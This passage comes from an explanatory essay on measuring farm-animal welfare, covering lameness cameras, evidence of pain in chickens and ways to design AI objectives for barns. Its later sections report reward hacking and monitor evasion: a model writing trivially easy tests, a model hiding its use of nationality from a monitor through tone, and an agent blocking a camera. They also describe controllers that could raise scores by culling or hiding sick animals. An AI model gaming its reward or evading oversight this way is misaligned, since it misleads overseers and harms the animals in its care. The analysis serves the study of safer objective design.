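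| Pair | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The two vets | 88.2% | 0.41 |
| First vet and camera | 86.2% | 0.37 |
| Second vet and camera | 86.2% | 0.32 |

Most cows were not lame, so two assessors could agree often even if they were poor at finding the lame ones. The second vet identified only 51% of the cows that the first vet called lame, and the camera identified the same share.

A better test is to check the cows' feet for lesions. Sensitivity is then the share of cows with bad lesions that an assessor calls lame, and specificity is the share of the other cows that the assessor calls sound. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues checked 84 cows for potentially painful lesions during hoof trimming. Siachos, Griffiths and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a fully automated 2-dimensional imaging system*, later studied 11 farms, where a vet recorded the lesions of 2,515 cows. A person had also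 recently scored 758 of these cows for lameness.

| Study | Assessor | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 cows, painful lesions | Camera | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| | Vet | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| 11 farms, severe lesions | Camera | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| | Vets | 0.60 | 0.78 |

The camera's apparent advantage in the smaller study rests on very few animals. The percentages imply that 21 cows had painful lesions, and that the camera found 11 of them and the vet six. But the camera also wrongly flagged 12 cows, against the vet's seven, so both classified the same number of cows correctly. In the larger study, the vets did slightly better on both detections and false alarms.

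If 100 cows in a herd of 1,000 had severe lesions, the camera would flag 53 of them and miss 47, based on the larger study's figures. It would also flag 234 of the other 900, so fewer than one in five flagged cows would have a severe lesion. Some of the other flagged cows would have milder lesions, though, and checking a healthy foot does much less harm than leaving an ulcer untreated.

The camera's main advantage is that it scores cows every day. Siachos and colleagues found that cows with severe lesions at trimming had scored higher than other cows for the previous 23 days. With a month of daily scores and the cut-offs that worked best for these cows, the camera detected more lesions than people did, but those cut-offs may work less well on other cows.

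### Do the alerts reduce lameness?

Prompt treatment seems to help. *The effects of early treatment for hindlimb lameness* reports a trial on four farms in which people scored cows every fortnight. A randomly selected group got treatment within 48 hours of being found lame, while cows under the farmers' usual approach waited a median of 65 days. The cows treated early had less severe lesions, and fewer of them were lame.

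A camera could make early treatment practical, but there is little evidence that it does. Cramer, Shepley and colleagues (2022), in *An evaluation of early intervention protocols*, tested CattleEye's alerts in a herd of 2,300. They picked cows whose scores had been rising for two weeks, sent those with odd numbers to the hoof trimmer and left those with even numbers as controls. Over the next 56 days, 11% of scores for the 64 cows sent for trimming were above the cow's previous maximum, compared with 13% for the 68 controls.

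Cramer and colleagues conclude that early intervention helped cows in their first lactation and cows with low initial scores. But the confidence interval for the first group includes zero, and the interval for the second just reaches zero. The outcome was the camera's score, and nobody reported whether the cows' feet were healthier. Three of the five researchers worked for CattleEye.

FarmingUK's *Autonomous detection system reduces lameness four-fold, study says* reports a larger effect. University of Liverpool researchers found that cows monitored by CattleEye on one large farm had a quarter as much severe lameness as other cows. The article doesn't explain how the researchers chose which cows to monitor. If the monitored cows were younger, for example, they might have had better feet anyway.

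Marks and Spencer could have settled the question by installing the cameras on a random half of its 46 farms first. Vets who didn't know which farms had them could then have examined the feet of cows on all 46.

### Does lameness hurt?

A limping cow may be in pain, but an animal can also walk badly because of a stiff joint or a heavy body. A system that treats lameness as a measure of suffering therefore needs some evidence that the two are correlated. The best-known attempt to provide such evidence used chickens.

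Danbury and colleagues (2000), in *Self-selection of the analgesic drug carprofen by lame broiler chickens*, taught lame and sound broilers to tell apart two feeds of different colours, one containing the painkiller carprofen. They then offered both feeds at once. Lame birds ate significantly more of the drugged feed than sound birds, and the lamer a bird was, the larger the share of drugged feed in its diet. The sound birds served as a control, because if carprofen simply made the feed tastier, they should have liked it just as much.

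The evidence that lame birds were reporting pain and asking for treatment is weaker than its fame suggests. Caplen, Baker and colleagues (2013), in *Thermal nociception as a measure of non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug effectiveness*, point out that birds differed in how much they ate and that their lameness changed during the experiment. At the end, the lame birds didn't have more carprofen in their blood than the sound ones, which is odd if they had been dosing themselves. Hothersall, Caplen and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of carprofen, meloxicam and butorphanol on broiler chickens' performance*, report that Siegel and colleagues failed to replicate the finding in 2011.

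Other researchers have given lame chickens painkillers and watched whether they move more easily.

- In *Effect of carprofen on lameness in broiler chickens*, lame birds took about 34 seconds to get through an obstacle course, or 18 seconds with carprofen. Sound birds took about 11 seconds with or without it.
- Hothersall and colleagues stood birds in four centimetres of tepid water, which chickens don't like sitting in. Lame birds stayed on their feet longer after carprofen or meloxicam, a similar drug. But in another test, in which birds had to cross a barrier between food and water, the drugs made no significant difference. Lame birds crossed about four times in five hours with meloxicam and three times without it, while sound birds crossed 14 or 15 times.
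- Knowledge Scotland's *Evidence of pain in broiler chickens* describes a study in which meloxicam didn't change how moderately lame birds walked or behaved.

Carprofen and meloxicam also reduce inflammation, so they might help a bird walk without relieving any pain. To separate these effects, Hothersall and colleagues tried butorphanol, an opioid that doesn't act on inflammation, but it seemed to make the birds sleepy. Caplen and colleagues injected an irritant into one hock of half their birds. The inflamed joint evidently made the leg more sensitive, because these birds reacted to a heated probe on the leg at a lower temperature than the others did (42.7°C against 43.7°C). Either drug removed the difference.

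The evidence makes it likely that many lame chickens are in pain, but it doesn't show how much pain a given limp indicates. *Thermal Nociceptive Threshold Testing Detects Altered Sensory Processing in Broiler Chickens* notes that lameness in broilers correlates only weakly with visible damage to their legs. Birds not classed as lame may also be suffering. Riber, Herskin and colleagues (2020), in *Are changes in behavior of fast-growing broilers with slight gait impairment*, found that the painkiller carprofen changed some behaviour even in birds with mild gait defects or none, possibly because pain had been limiting what they did.

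The evidence that lameness hurts cows includes their foot lesions and experiments in which lame cattle responded abnormally to heat or pressure. Foot ulcers and infections hurt people, and there is little reason to think cows are different.

### What an animal's choices can show

Preference tests are worth understanding even if Danbury's result doesn't hold up, because they are the nearest thing to asking an animal how it feels. The animal chooses between two experiences, whereas a person who scores a limp has to decide what the limp means.

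The choice can also be between places rather than foods. Nasr, Browne and colleagues (2013), in *Positive affective state induced by opioid analgesia in laying hens*, trained hens to associate one place with an injection of the painkiller butorphanol and another with an injection of salt water. If a hen with a broken keel later favours the place linked to the painkiller, and a healthy hen doesn't, the drug has probably relieved something unpleasant. Nasr and colleagues concluded that the drug put hens with fractures in a better state.

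An animal's failure to choose a painkiller is harder to interpret, because the animal may be in pain that the drug doesn't relieve. *Self-administration of an Analgesic Does Not Alleviate Pain in Beak Trimmed Chickens* offered carprofen to hens with trimmed beaks and concluded that the drug doesn't work on pain from severed nerves.

Animals also choose for the short term. A chicken may learn that one feed makes her legs feel better within hours, but she can't choose a slower-growing body that would have spared her the pain. Given the chance, a cow will eat enough grain to make herself seriously ill. An animal's current wants are therefore good evidence of how she feels now, but weaker evidence of what will be good for her next month.

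A preference test can rank only the options it includes. A cow that prefers a rubber mat to concrete may still prefer pasture to both. An animal's choices also depend on its past conditions. A hen from a cage may avoid open ground at first and come to love it after a few weeks, so a test on her first day could give the wrong result.

If an AI system controlled the options and its reward depended on how often cows chose the bedding it provided, it could make the alternative worse. It could also rear calves on whatever surface was cheapest, so that they grew up preferring it.

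The Marks and Spencer system records how long cows lie down. Lying time works a little like a preference test, since a cow will lie down for longer in a stall that suits her, but she may also do so because her feet hurt. If a comfort score rose with every extra hour of lying, lameness could raise it. The published comparisons with vets tested only the mobility score, so they can't show whether the comfort score avoids this problem.

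### Barns that pursue welfare and output together

Some systems monitor both an animal's welfare and its output. *Poultry Farm Intelligence* (Panagi, Karatsiolis and colleagues, 2025) describes one called PoultryFI and reports a test of it on a cage-free egg farm in Cyprus with about 750 hens. Cameras measure how much the flock moves, and microphones pick up unusual sounds. Other software counts the eggs and forecasts production over the next ten days. The system then advises the farmer, for example to turn on the fans or check the water.

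The sound model learned from 50 days of recordings on the farm, and it flags sounds that differ from them. Panagi and colleagues linked these unusual sounds to events such as attacks by predators. They trained the model this way because they think people can't label chickens' emotions reliably. Systems that score newborns' pain can copy human raters' mistakes. This model avoids that problem, but it treats whatever is usual on the farm as normal. If the hens had been in pain for all 50 days, the model would not have flagged the sounds of hens in pain.

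The researchers also used the movement and sound data to forecast egg production. In the model they chose, adding these data cut the average error from 0.04 to 0.01 eggs per hen per day. This suggests the data reflect something that affects laying, but adding them didn't improve a second type of model, and the test covered only a few weeks. Nobody compared the data with an independent measure of welfare, such as wounds or broken bones. Panagi and colleagues say researchers still need to study how the system's advice affects welfare.

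Welfare and output often go together. Sick animals grow badly, and frightened hens may lay fewer eggs. Lame cows give less milk and are less fertile, and a case of lameness costs an average of £330, according to FarmingUK's article on the Liverpool study. Even a farmer who cared only about money would have a good reason to treat many lame cows.

The two aims part over fast growth, since fast-growing broilers are more likely to go lame. Suppose a faster-growing breed earns 10% more per sound bird than a slower one but leaves 6% of the birds lame, and each lame bird earns a fifth less than a sound one. Compared with a slower breed that had no lameness at all, income still rises:

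$$1.10 \times (0.94 + 0.06 \times 0.80) \approx 1.087.$$

The farmer earns almost 9% more with the faster breed, and lameness reduces the gain by only about one percentage point. A controller that maximised income would choose that breed, however much the lame birds suffered.

Production and welfare can also conflict over when an animal should die. Panagi and colleagues write that their forecasts can help farmers decide when to cull a flock whose production is about to fall. A hen who lays fewer eggs may still be healthy and have good months ahead of her. Killing her then raises the farm's average eggs per hen, and the movement and sound data would not show the harm to her.

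A person currently decides whether to follow the system's advice. In one case, it warns the farmer that there is too much noise or movement and adds, "This could affect the egg production." Panagi and colleagues suggest that future versions could use reinforcement learning to control the climate and feeding automatically. Somebody would then have to decide how much weight the system should give to a flock's fear when the birds are still laying as well as ever.

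### Culling the lame cows

A dairy farm can also improve its lameness score by killing cows. In a herd where conditions are steady,

$$\text{cows lame at any time} = \text{new cases per month} \times \text{months each case stays in the herd}.$$

A lame cow drops out of the count when she recovers or is sent to slaughter. Suppose a herd of 100 cows has five new cases of lameness a month, and the farm replaces every cow it culls with a sound one.

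| What the farm does | Months each case stays | Cows lame at any time | Lame cows culled per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats cows late | 4 | 20 | 0 |
| Treats cows promptly | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Culls every lame cow within a week or so | 0.25 | About 1 | 60 |

Culling lame cows gives by far the best score, but it doesn't fix the hard floors or badly designed stalls that may have lamed them, and their replacements go lame at the same rate.

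Replacing 60 cows a year would ruin most farms, so a farmer is unlikely to do it, but the financial loss would not deter an AI system rewarded only for the score. The more realistic danger is that a farm under pressure from a retailer culls the cows with chronic lameness, because they stay in the count longest, even though some of them could have recovered.

Early detection makes this kind of gaming easier. Because scores start rising weeks before a severe lesion shows up at trimming, a farm could sell a cow before her score reached 50. Counting new cases wouldn't expose this, because she would never become one. Someone would have to check which cows left the herd and how their scores had changed beforehand. Similarly, the mortality figure in the Danish broiler rules includes birds that staff kill.

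Penalising every cull would be a mistake, because a quick death may be much better than months of treatment for a cow with an incurable joint infection. A cow missing from the camera's records is also not always a sign of gaming, since the farm may be resting her in a straw pen, which is good care.

Breeding could reduce new cases of lameness. Dairy News Australia's *US study looks at lameness* describes a project that feeds CattleEye's data into American breeding programmes, so that farmers can choose bulls whose daughters are less likely to go lame. But the camera can't distinguish a cow with sound feet from one who walks normally on sore ones. Caplen and colleagues note that prey animals may hide signs of pain from predators. Breeding from camera scores alone could therefore favour the cows that hide pain best. Breeders could guard against this by also using the lesions that hoof trimmers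 record.

### Objections to the cameras

Specialists in lameness want proof that these tools work. The *Position statement on the use of automated detection methods for lameness* from AHDB, a British farming body, recommends that independent researchers test each system against both human scores and foot lesions, preferably on several farms, including some not used to train the algorithm. It also recommends regular calibration, so that farms can be compared fairly, and says people should keep scoring cows by eye and checking their feet after a camera is installed. CattleEye's mobility score does fairly well by this standard, since the Liverpool researchers tested it against human scores and lesions and published the results.

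The industry replies that waiting for perfect tools leaves cows lame. This is a strong argument, because the alternative on most farms is the farmer's own judgment, not an expert vet's. Farmers usually estimate lameness in their herds at only a third or a quarter of the true figure, according to *Grazing Cow Behavior's Association with Mild and Moderate Lameness*. A camera that misses half the severe lesions may still find many lame cows that nobody had noticed.

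Critics of intensive farming argue that monitoring makes it easier to keep animals in conditions that harm them, and lets retailers present those conditions as humane. Better validation wouldn't answer this objection. CattleEye's own case for its product lends the objection some support. Its British business development manager, Roger Allen, told FarmingUK that human monitoring is hard to sustain on farms with hundreds or thousands of cows. A farm whose staff can't watch over that many cows could keep fewer of them instead of installing cameras.

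The critics are probably right that cameras will make some very large herds more workable. But failing to notice lameness doesn't help the cows who are lame today, and the data can also reveal problems with a farm's housing, as they did on the trial farms that redesigned their stalls. Much depends on whether retailers act on problems that are expensive to fix. If the scores showed that cows walked better after a summer at pasture, Marks and Spencer would have to decide whether to pay its farmers for more grazing, during which the cameras would record much less of the cows.

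## Ways to combine inputs, outcomes and independent audits in one objective

A retailer that paid for more grazing because its cows walked better would be using an outcome to choose an input. An AI system's objective can also combine the two. There are four basic designs:

- Inputs only: the system follows a fixed recipe, such as a set depth of litter and amount of space.
- Outcomes only: the system does whatever gives the best scores on the animals themselves.
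- Outcomes above input floors: the system improves the outcome scores but may not let certain inputs fall below a minimum.
- Inputs with an outcome audit: the system follows a recipe, and people use outcomes to check whether the recipe works, without rewarding the system for them.

The Danish broiler rules come close to judging outcomes on top of minimum input requirements, since producers can improve foot scores in their own way but must provide litter and stay within a density limit. AssureWel was closer to input requirements with an outcome audit. Farms had to follow rules on resources, and assessors recorded feather loss but didn't set a maximum.

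### The four designs in one barn

The designs are easy to compare in a barn whose controller splits ten units of effort between foot health, $m$, and freedom of movement, $u$. Welfare is $\sqrt{m} + \sqrt{u}$, but the camera records only the animals' feet.

If the objective rewards only inputs, welfare depends on the mix of inputs the designer specifies. A designer who somehow knew that (5, 5) was best would get the highest possible welfare, 4.47, and one who guessed badly would get less.

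When the objective includes only outcomes, the controller chooses (10, 0) and welfare is 3.16. Children can respond to rewards similarly. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, recounts how the economist Joshua Gans paid his daughter a dollar each time she helped her little brother use the toilet. Gans soon found that she was force-feeding the boy water.

Outcomes above input floors is a constrained problem. With a floor of 3 on freedom of movement, the controller has to solve

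$$\max_{m,\,u}\ \sqrt{m} \quad \text{subject to} \quad m + u \le 10, \quad u \ge 3.$$

Its best choice is now (7, 3), and welfare is 4.38. The camera still can't measure freedom of movement, so in practice the designer would set the floor on something that produces it, such as space per bird.

The floor's exact level isn't critical, since any floor from 2 to 8 gives welfare of at least 4.24 in this barn. But it has to be on an attribute that matters to the birds and that the controller would otherwise neglect. A floor of 3 on foot health would change nothing, because the controller already puts all its effort there. If the rules instead required three units of effort on hanging up old CDs that the birds ignore, the controller would put the other seven into foot health, and welfare would be 2.65, lower than with no floor.

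The minimum also has to be a hard limit that gains elsewhere cannot outweigh. Amiri's cattle-barn controller instead adds up weighted penalties, so a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh a safety risk. If the ten-unit barn had a penalty of 0.1 for each unit of movement below 3, the controller would incur the full 0.3 penalty to raise its foot reward by 0.52, and the birds would be back at (10, 0).

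The ideal recipe has looked unbeatable so far because there was nothing to discover. Suppose leaking drinkers are keeping the litter wet, and fixing the drinkers would make each unit of effort on feet twice as effective. A controller rewarded for foot health can find this out by trial and error, while one that follows a recipe has no incentive to experiment.

| Design | Split of effort | Welfare, no leaks to find | Welfare, leaks to find |
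|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs only, with the ideal recipe | (5, 5) | 4.47 | 4.47 |
| Outcomes only | (10, 0) | 3.16 | 4.47 |
| Outcomes above a floor of 3 | (7, 3) | 4.38 | 5.47 |
| Inputs with an outcome audit | (5, 5) | 4.47 | 4.47, then 5.40 once people fix the leaks |

Optimizing outcomes above input floors works well in both cases and doesn't require the designer to know the ideal inputs. Optimizing inputs and auditing outcomes is slower, because somebody has to notice that the feet could be better and work out why. But it is safer where one bad experiment could kill, as with drug doses, and the outcome measure stays more trustworthy because the system has no incentive to manipulate it.

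A designer can also use both, by rewarding one outcome above input floors and auditing another.

### Held-out audits

A held-out audit works because the system gains nothing by improving the audited measure, so a good result is most likely due to good care.

Such an audit can reveal that a system is doing its task badly even as its reward rises. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write tests for a programming task and then write code that passed them. They rewarded it for writing correct tests and for passing them, but not for making the tests thorough. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write very easy tests. Its reward rose, but its code did badly on a separate set of high-quality tests that were not used to calculate the reward.

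If the developers had added those separate tests to the reward, the model would probably have written better code, and that is often a good trade. But a high test score would no longer have been independent evidence, so the developers would have needed a new audit. Similarly, a farm that starts rewarding its controller for unbroken keel bones has to audit something else.

In another of these experiments, a model rewrote loan applications and then accepted or rejected them. Using the applicant's nationality would have improved the model's score, but a monitor penalised any mention of it. The monitor found almost no mentions, yet when the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the model's decisions changed. It had learned to hint at nationality through its tone, describing an English woman's finances more negatively than those of an otherwise identical Welsh woman.

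Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to breeding bacteria that resist antibiotics. Their experiment is poor evidence for the comparison, because the model hid mentions of nationality even in a run where they accidentally rewarded such mentions. The small training run in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* report is better evidence, because penalizing a model's written reasoning led it to mention fewer of its hacks. In any case, the monitor's clean record meant very little, and a test that was not part of the reward exposed the problem.

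An audit can also lose its value without ever entering the reward. Suppose it wrongly passes a bad controller 5% of the time, and a company keeps adjusting its controller and resubmitting it until it passes. After 20 bad versions, the chance that at least one has passed is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

A company may pass an audit just by retrying it, even if the company acts in good faith throughout. To prevent this, an auditor could limit the number of attempts, change the measure between them, and require the company to explain a failure before trying again.

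### How many animals to examine

If a share $p$ of the animals have some condition and an auditor examines $n$ of them at random, the chance of missing it completely is about

$$(1 - p)^n.$$

An auditor who examines 50 animals has about a 0.5% chance of missing a condition that affects 10% of the group, but about a 36% chance of missing one that affects 2%. In a barn of 30,000 hens, 2% is 600 birds. To reduce the chance of missing the rarer condition to 5%, she would need to examine 149 animals.

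These figures assume that she recognises every case. If she notices only half, as vets and cameras did with some lame cows, the chance of finding no cases among 50 animals rises to about 8% for the more common condition and 61% for the rarer one.

The sample also has to be random. Sick hens may sit in corners or under equipment, so an auditor who examines the nearest 50 can easily miss most of them. She should also arrive unannounced and get a list of the animals that have recently died or left, since a sample of the animals still there won't include them.

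### Combining several outcomes

Most objectives will need more than one outcome, and the simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum,

$$S = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_k x_k,$$

where each $x$ is a score and each $w$ is its weight. The weights are easy to publish and argue about. But a sum lets a gain on one outcome pay for a loss on another. If feather cover and unbroken bones have equal weight, a system can offset ten more broken keels per hundred hens by saving ten hens from feather loss, and it will do so if feathers are cheaper to protect.

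Averaging over animals has a similar problem. Imagine one barn in which all 100 hens score 8 out of 10 for welfare, and another in which 95 score 9 and five score 0. The second barn has the higher average, 8.55 against 8, even though five of its hens are faring very badly.

A designer could instead maximise the welfare of the worst-off hen, which favours the first barn. This would be a bad rule if taken literally, because the system might spend the whole farm's effort on one incurably ill bird while thousands of others got worse. Averaging the welfare of the worst-off tenth is a reasonable compromise, and gives 8 for the first barn and 4.5 for the second. But the worst-off tenth of a 50-bird sample is only five birds, so this score will vary a lot by chance unless the system can monitor birds individually.

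Another approach measures different harms in a common unit, time. Welfare Footprint, a research group that studies farm animals, estimates how long an average animal spends in pain at each of four intensities: annoying, hurtful, disabling and excruciating. It combines evidence such as hormone levels, cries and posture because individual indicators, it warns, usually give only a partial picture of welfare. The method extends Broom's idea of measuring both how bad a problem is and how long it lasts, and it lets researchers compare a sore foot with a broken bone.

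Somebody still has to decide how the intensities compare. Suppose that treating a foot causes ten minutes of excruciating pain, and leaving it alone causes 500 hours of annoying pain. If a minute of excruciating pain is as bad as 100 hours of annoying pain, the treatment is as bad as 1,000 hours of annoying pain, and the system should leave the foot alone. If a minute is only as bad as ten hours, the treatment is as bad as 100 hours, and the system should treat the foot. Anima International, an animal charity, cites 100 hours in its newsletter as an example of a figure too specific to be confident about. It describes animal ethicists as ranging from "divided to downright clueless" on questions like this.

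The newsletter suggests training AI systems on many practical decisions that people agree about and letting them infer the general rule. This could help set rough weights, but it's unclear whether a rule learned from easy cases would work in hard ones. Until that's clear, it seems best to report the hours at each intensity separately and put a strict ceiling on the worst kind. In the foot example, a ceiling might also lead the system to consider an anaesthetic, which would be better than either option.

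### Counting the animals that die or leave

All these scores can improve when a suffering animal disappears. Suppose a barn has 100 hens, scored on a scale where 0 is neutral and negative numbers indicate suffering. Ninety-five hens are at +8 and five sick ones are at −5. Treatment would raise the sick hens to +4.

| What the system does | Average of living hens | Average with removed hens still counted |
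|---|---|---|
| Leaves the sick hens alone | 7.35 | 7.35 |
| Kills them | 8.00 | 7.35 |
| Treats them | 7.80 | 7.80 |

If only living hens count, killing the sick ones gives the best score. The last column keeps every hen in the average until the day she was originally due to leave. After a hen dies or goes elsewhere, she counts as

$$\min(\text{her last score},\ 0).$$

A hen at −5 therefore stays at −5 after the system gets rid of her, so it gains nothing by removing her. A healthy hen at +8 drops to 0, so the score falls if the system kills her for laying fewer eggs. Treating the sick hens is now the best option.

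A system could still get around this rule by predicting an illness and removing the hen while she was at +1, so that she would count as 0 instead of −5. But a quick death is sometimes best, and a system shouldn't have to keep a dying hen alive to show that it isn't gaming the score. A vet whose pay doesn't depend on the score should therefore approve removals, and auditors should check a sample of them. A nursing home's score could likewise include discharged residents, using reports from wherever they went.

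Christian finds an extreme version of this problem in E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops*, in which a machine feeds and houses all of humanity. It destroys infants who seem likely to grow too strong, on the grounds that they would never be happy in the life it provides. The machine would score very well on the average happiness of the survivors. Christian concludes that a carer has to accept those in its care as they are.

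### Treating the written objective as evidence

The methods described so far require a designer to write down floors, weights and scores. Alignment researchers have developed methods for designers who can't state exactly what they want, but these usually assume that somebody knows what that is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* models the true goal as the designer's, and a related paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), assumes that people could in principle specify their own preferences if they had enough time. But even a farmer who had specified all her own preferences might not know whether her hens' feet hurt.

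In inverse reward design, the system treats the written objective as evidence of what the designer meant. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a robot that has to reach a target. Its designer writes an objective that works well on test maps of grass and dirt, but forgets that the real world also contains lava. A robot that took the objective literally might drive through the lava.

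Their model says how likely a designer with true goal $w^*$ is to write the objective $\tilde w$:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\!\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \tilde w\right]\right).$$

Here $\phi(\xi)$ describes what the robot does on the test maps when it follows $\tilde w$, and $\beta$ is how skilled the designer is. The formula means that she is more likely to write an objective if it produces good results in the setting she has in mind. The robot works backwards from the written objective to the goals she might have had. "Avoid lava" and "ignore lava" would have produced the same behaviour on maps without lava, so the robot can't tell from the written objective which she meant. It therefore chooses the route that does best under the worst plausible goal, which goes round the lava.

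This could help in a barn. If a designer tested her foot-score objective only in barns with litter, the test would give no evidence of what she thinks of mesh platforms, so a cautious controller would avoid them, even though they might give the birds perfect feet.

The weakness is the assumption that the written objective worked well in the tests. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) describes the designer as knowing the true reward "implicitly". But if the birds in the test barns were miserable and she didn't notice, the system would take their condition as evidence of what she wanted. Caution can make this worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that their robot performed best when it used average conditions in the training setting as its reference point, which in farming would mean existing practice. They also admit that a cautious robot avoids unfamiliar good things, which for a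 dairy cow might include pasture.

Later work makes the uncertainty easier to use. In an example from *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent knows the value of every tile on a map except one. On average, it values the direct route through the unknown tile at 8.0 and a detour at 5.2, so it takes the direct route. If it subtracts two standard deviations to allow for its uncertainty, the direct route's value drops to 2.7 and it takes the detour.

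*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) relaxes the assumption that the written objective already works well, and uses feedback to repair objectives that cause very bad behaviour. This would help a designer who can recognise bad behaviour, but she may not notice it when the result is a barn full of quiet, uncomfortable birds.

### Putting a guardian in the silent being's place

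In an assistance game, the system learns its goal from a partner who knows it. Researchers have recently made such games much more practical. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for Minecraft, the block-building computer game. Only the player knows which of more than $10^{400}$ possible houses she wants. A simulated player working alone finished 71% of the house with about 200 building actions. With the assistant's help, she finished 80% using 158. The assistant also learned from corrections. When it built walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

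Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* that a human and an assistant can learn to cooperate efficiently over many rounds. In the long run, their algorithms guarantee at least $1 - 1/e$ (about 63%) of the reward that the best pair of fixed strategies would earn. No efficient algorithm can guarantee more unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* gives an exact solution for cases where a single step can resolve everything the robot is unsure about.

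All this relies on the human knowing the goal. In the game that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study, she observes it directly in every round, and both players learn the reward afterwards. A guardian of a hen or a baby observes neither. What the guardian seems to want can be written as

$$\theta_G = \theta_B + b + \varepsilon,$$

where $\theta_B$ is what would be good for the being, $b$ is the pull of the guardian's own interests, and $\varepsilon$ is the guardian's mistakes. By watching for long enough, an assistant could average out mistakes that vary at random. It would then serve $\theta_B + b$ very efficiently. It also couldn't average out a mistake that the guardian always makes.

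A farmer's $b$ includes the income from eggs, and a daughter's may include her exhaustion. *AI Ethics and Value Alignment for Nonhuman Animals* (2021) argues that AI systems would make better custodians of animals than people, because people are biased by wanting meat, milk and leather. It proposes giving the systems raw data on animals' bodies and behaviour instead of people's conclusions. This would remove some of the bias, but somebody would still have to supply a standard for judging which heart rates and movements are good or bad.

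It would be better to have several guardians with different interests, such as a farmer, a vet and an animal charity, and to check their judgement against evidence from the animals, including preference tests. Parents and nurses could check each other in a similar way, but people checking each other won't catch a mistake they all share.

Even a well-informed guardian may have to go against what the being wants. Christian points out that a system that only adopted people's apparent goals would help a compulsive gambler to gamble, and would have trouble learning from a child or an old person who can't demonstrate what they need. He offers several grounds on which a carer might refuse a request, including what is objectively good for the person and what their future self would want. A toddler will probably grow up to be glad that somebody kept him away from the electrical socket. Ruth, the retired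 judge with dementia, will have no wiser future self who could approve of a carer's decision, which is partly why it matters so much whether her past self should have a say.

### Rewarding approved steps instead of results

The name MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system gets credit for a step if good scores follow later. With MONA, it gets credit only for the immediate reward and for an overseer's judgement of whether the step is a good idea:

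$$\text{chosen action} = \arg\max_a \left[\, r(s, a) + A(s, a) \,\right].$$

Here $s$ is the current situation, $r$ is the immediate reward, and $A$ is the overseer's approval, which she gives without waiting for the outcome.

If a controller can move sick hens to a pen the camera doesn't cover, and it gets a flock score the next day, ordinary training would teach it to move them because that raises the score. MONA wouldn't teach it to do this unless the overseer thought the move was good for the hens. This holds even if she doesn't know the camera misses that pen.

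In the programming experiment, the model trained with MONA earned less reward than the ordinary one but wrote much better code. In the loan experiment, nationality didn't affect the MONA model's decisions. But the method failed when approval depended on results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened after a fixed copy of the model completed the task, the model again covertly used nationality.

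MONA also can't stop a trick that takes only one step. If an overseer mistakes a baby's relaxed face for comfort, the system could earn her approval with a single dose of a paralysing drug. The system also won't learn excellent strategies that no overseer would recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues thought in early 2025 that AI systems didn't yet need MONA.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested what happens when the overseer is imperfect. In a small simulated world, an agent should push one box into a hole, but it can cheat by blocking a camera and pushing in two. In the original experiments, ordinary training led to cheating 91.5% of the time, while MONA with perfect approval led to no cheating and the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect approval with a model that had learned to predict it. The best version still didn't cheat, but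 it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. These were short pilot runs, with at most 3,072 training steps against about a million in the original, so the agent may have needed more training. They don't yet show that learned approval is safe or useful.

For beings that can't report their welfare, the main difficulty is that the overseer has to predict which steps will help. MONA guards against tricks she hasn't thought of, but it reproduces her mistakes. If a nurse believes sucrose relieves pain, a system trained on her approval will give it before every heel lance, whether or not she is right.

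The overseer therefore needs to learn from outcomes, even though her approval of a particular step mustn't depend on its outcome. She could occasionally update her general views using trials and held-out audits. This amounts to inputs with an outcome audit, except that the overseer's judgement replaces a written recipe. If she updated after every flock, however, the system would in effect be learning from outcomes again.

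### Frozen practice and the cost of checking

Input floors can keep bad practice in place. Doctors once capped preterm babies' oxygen to protect their eyes, and the cap probably killed many more babies than it saved from blindness. A floor can go wrong in the same way as this ceiling, because a system that has to obey it can't find out that a lower level would be better.

A floor can also be too low, and the system will usually provide no more than the floor requires. The controller in the ten-unit barn never gives the birds more than 3 units of movement. Raising the floor to 4 would raise the movement term of welfare by 0.27 and lower the foot term by 0.20, so the birds would be better off, but the controller cannot detect this.

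Floors should therefore have a review date. Regulators could also let a few farms go below a floor in a controlled trial, provided independent assessors stop the trial if the animals do worse. A trial like this is riskier when it involves the care of babies than when it tests litter depth on a farm, and some floors, such as access to water, are not worth testing.

Audits use money that could otherwise be spent on care. AssureWel's assessors had about half an hour per farm to score 50 hens, so scoring 149 hens would take around an hour and a half. Brain recordings of newborns take far more time and equipment. An auditor whom the farm chooses and pays also has a reason to be lenient, so it would be better for a regulator or retailer to assign auditors and charge every farm a fee.

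AI could make it cheaper to audit for mistakes in care, because a thousand barns may run the same software and share its mistakes, whereas human farmers make different ones. An auditor who examined three randomly chosen hens in each of 50 such barns would have about a 95% chance of finding a condition that the software caused in 2% of hens everywhere. She could still easily miss a problem confined to one barn, such as a broken fan.
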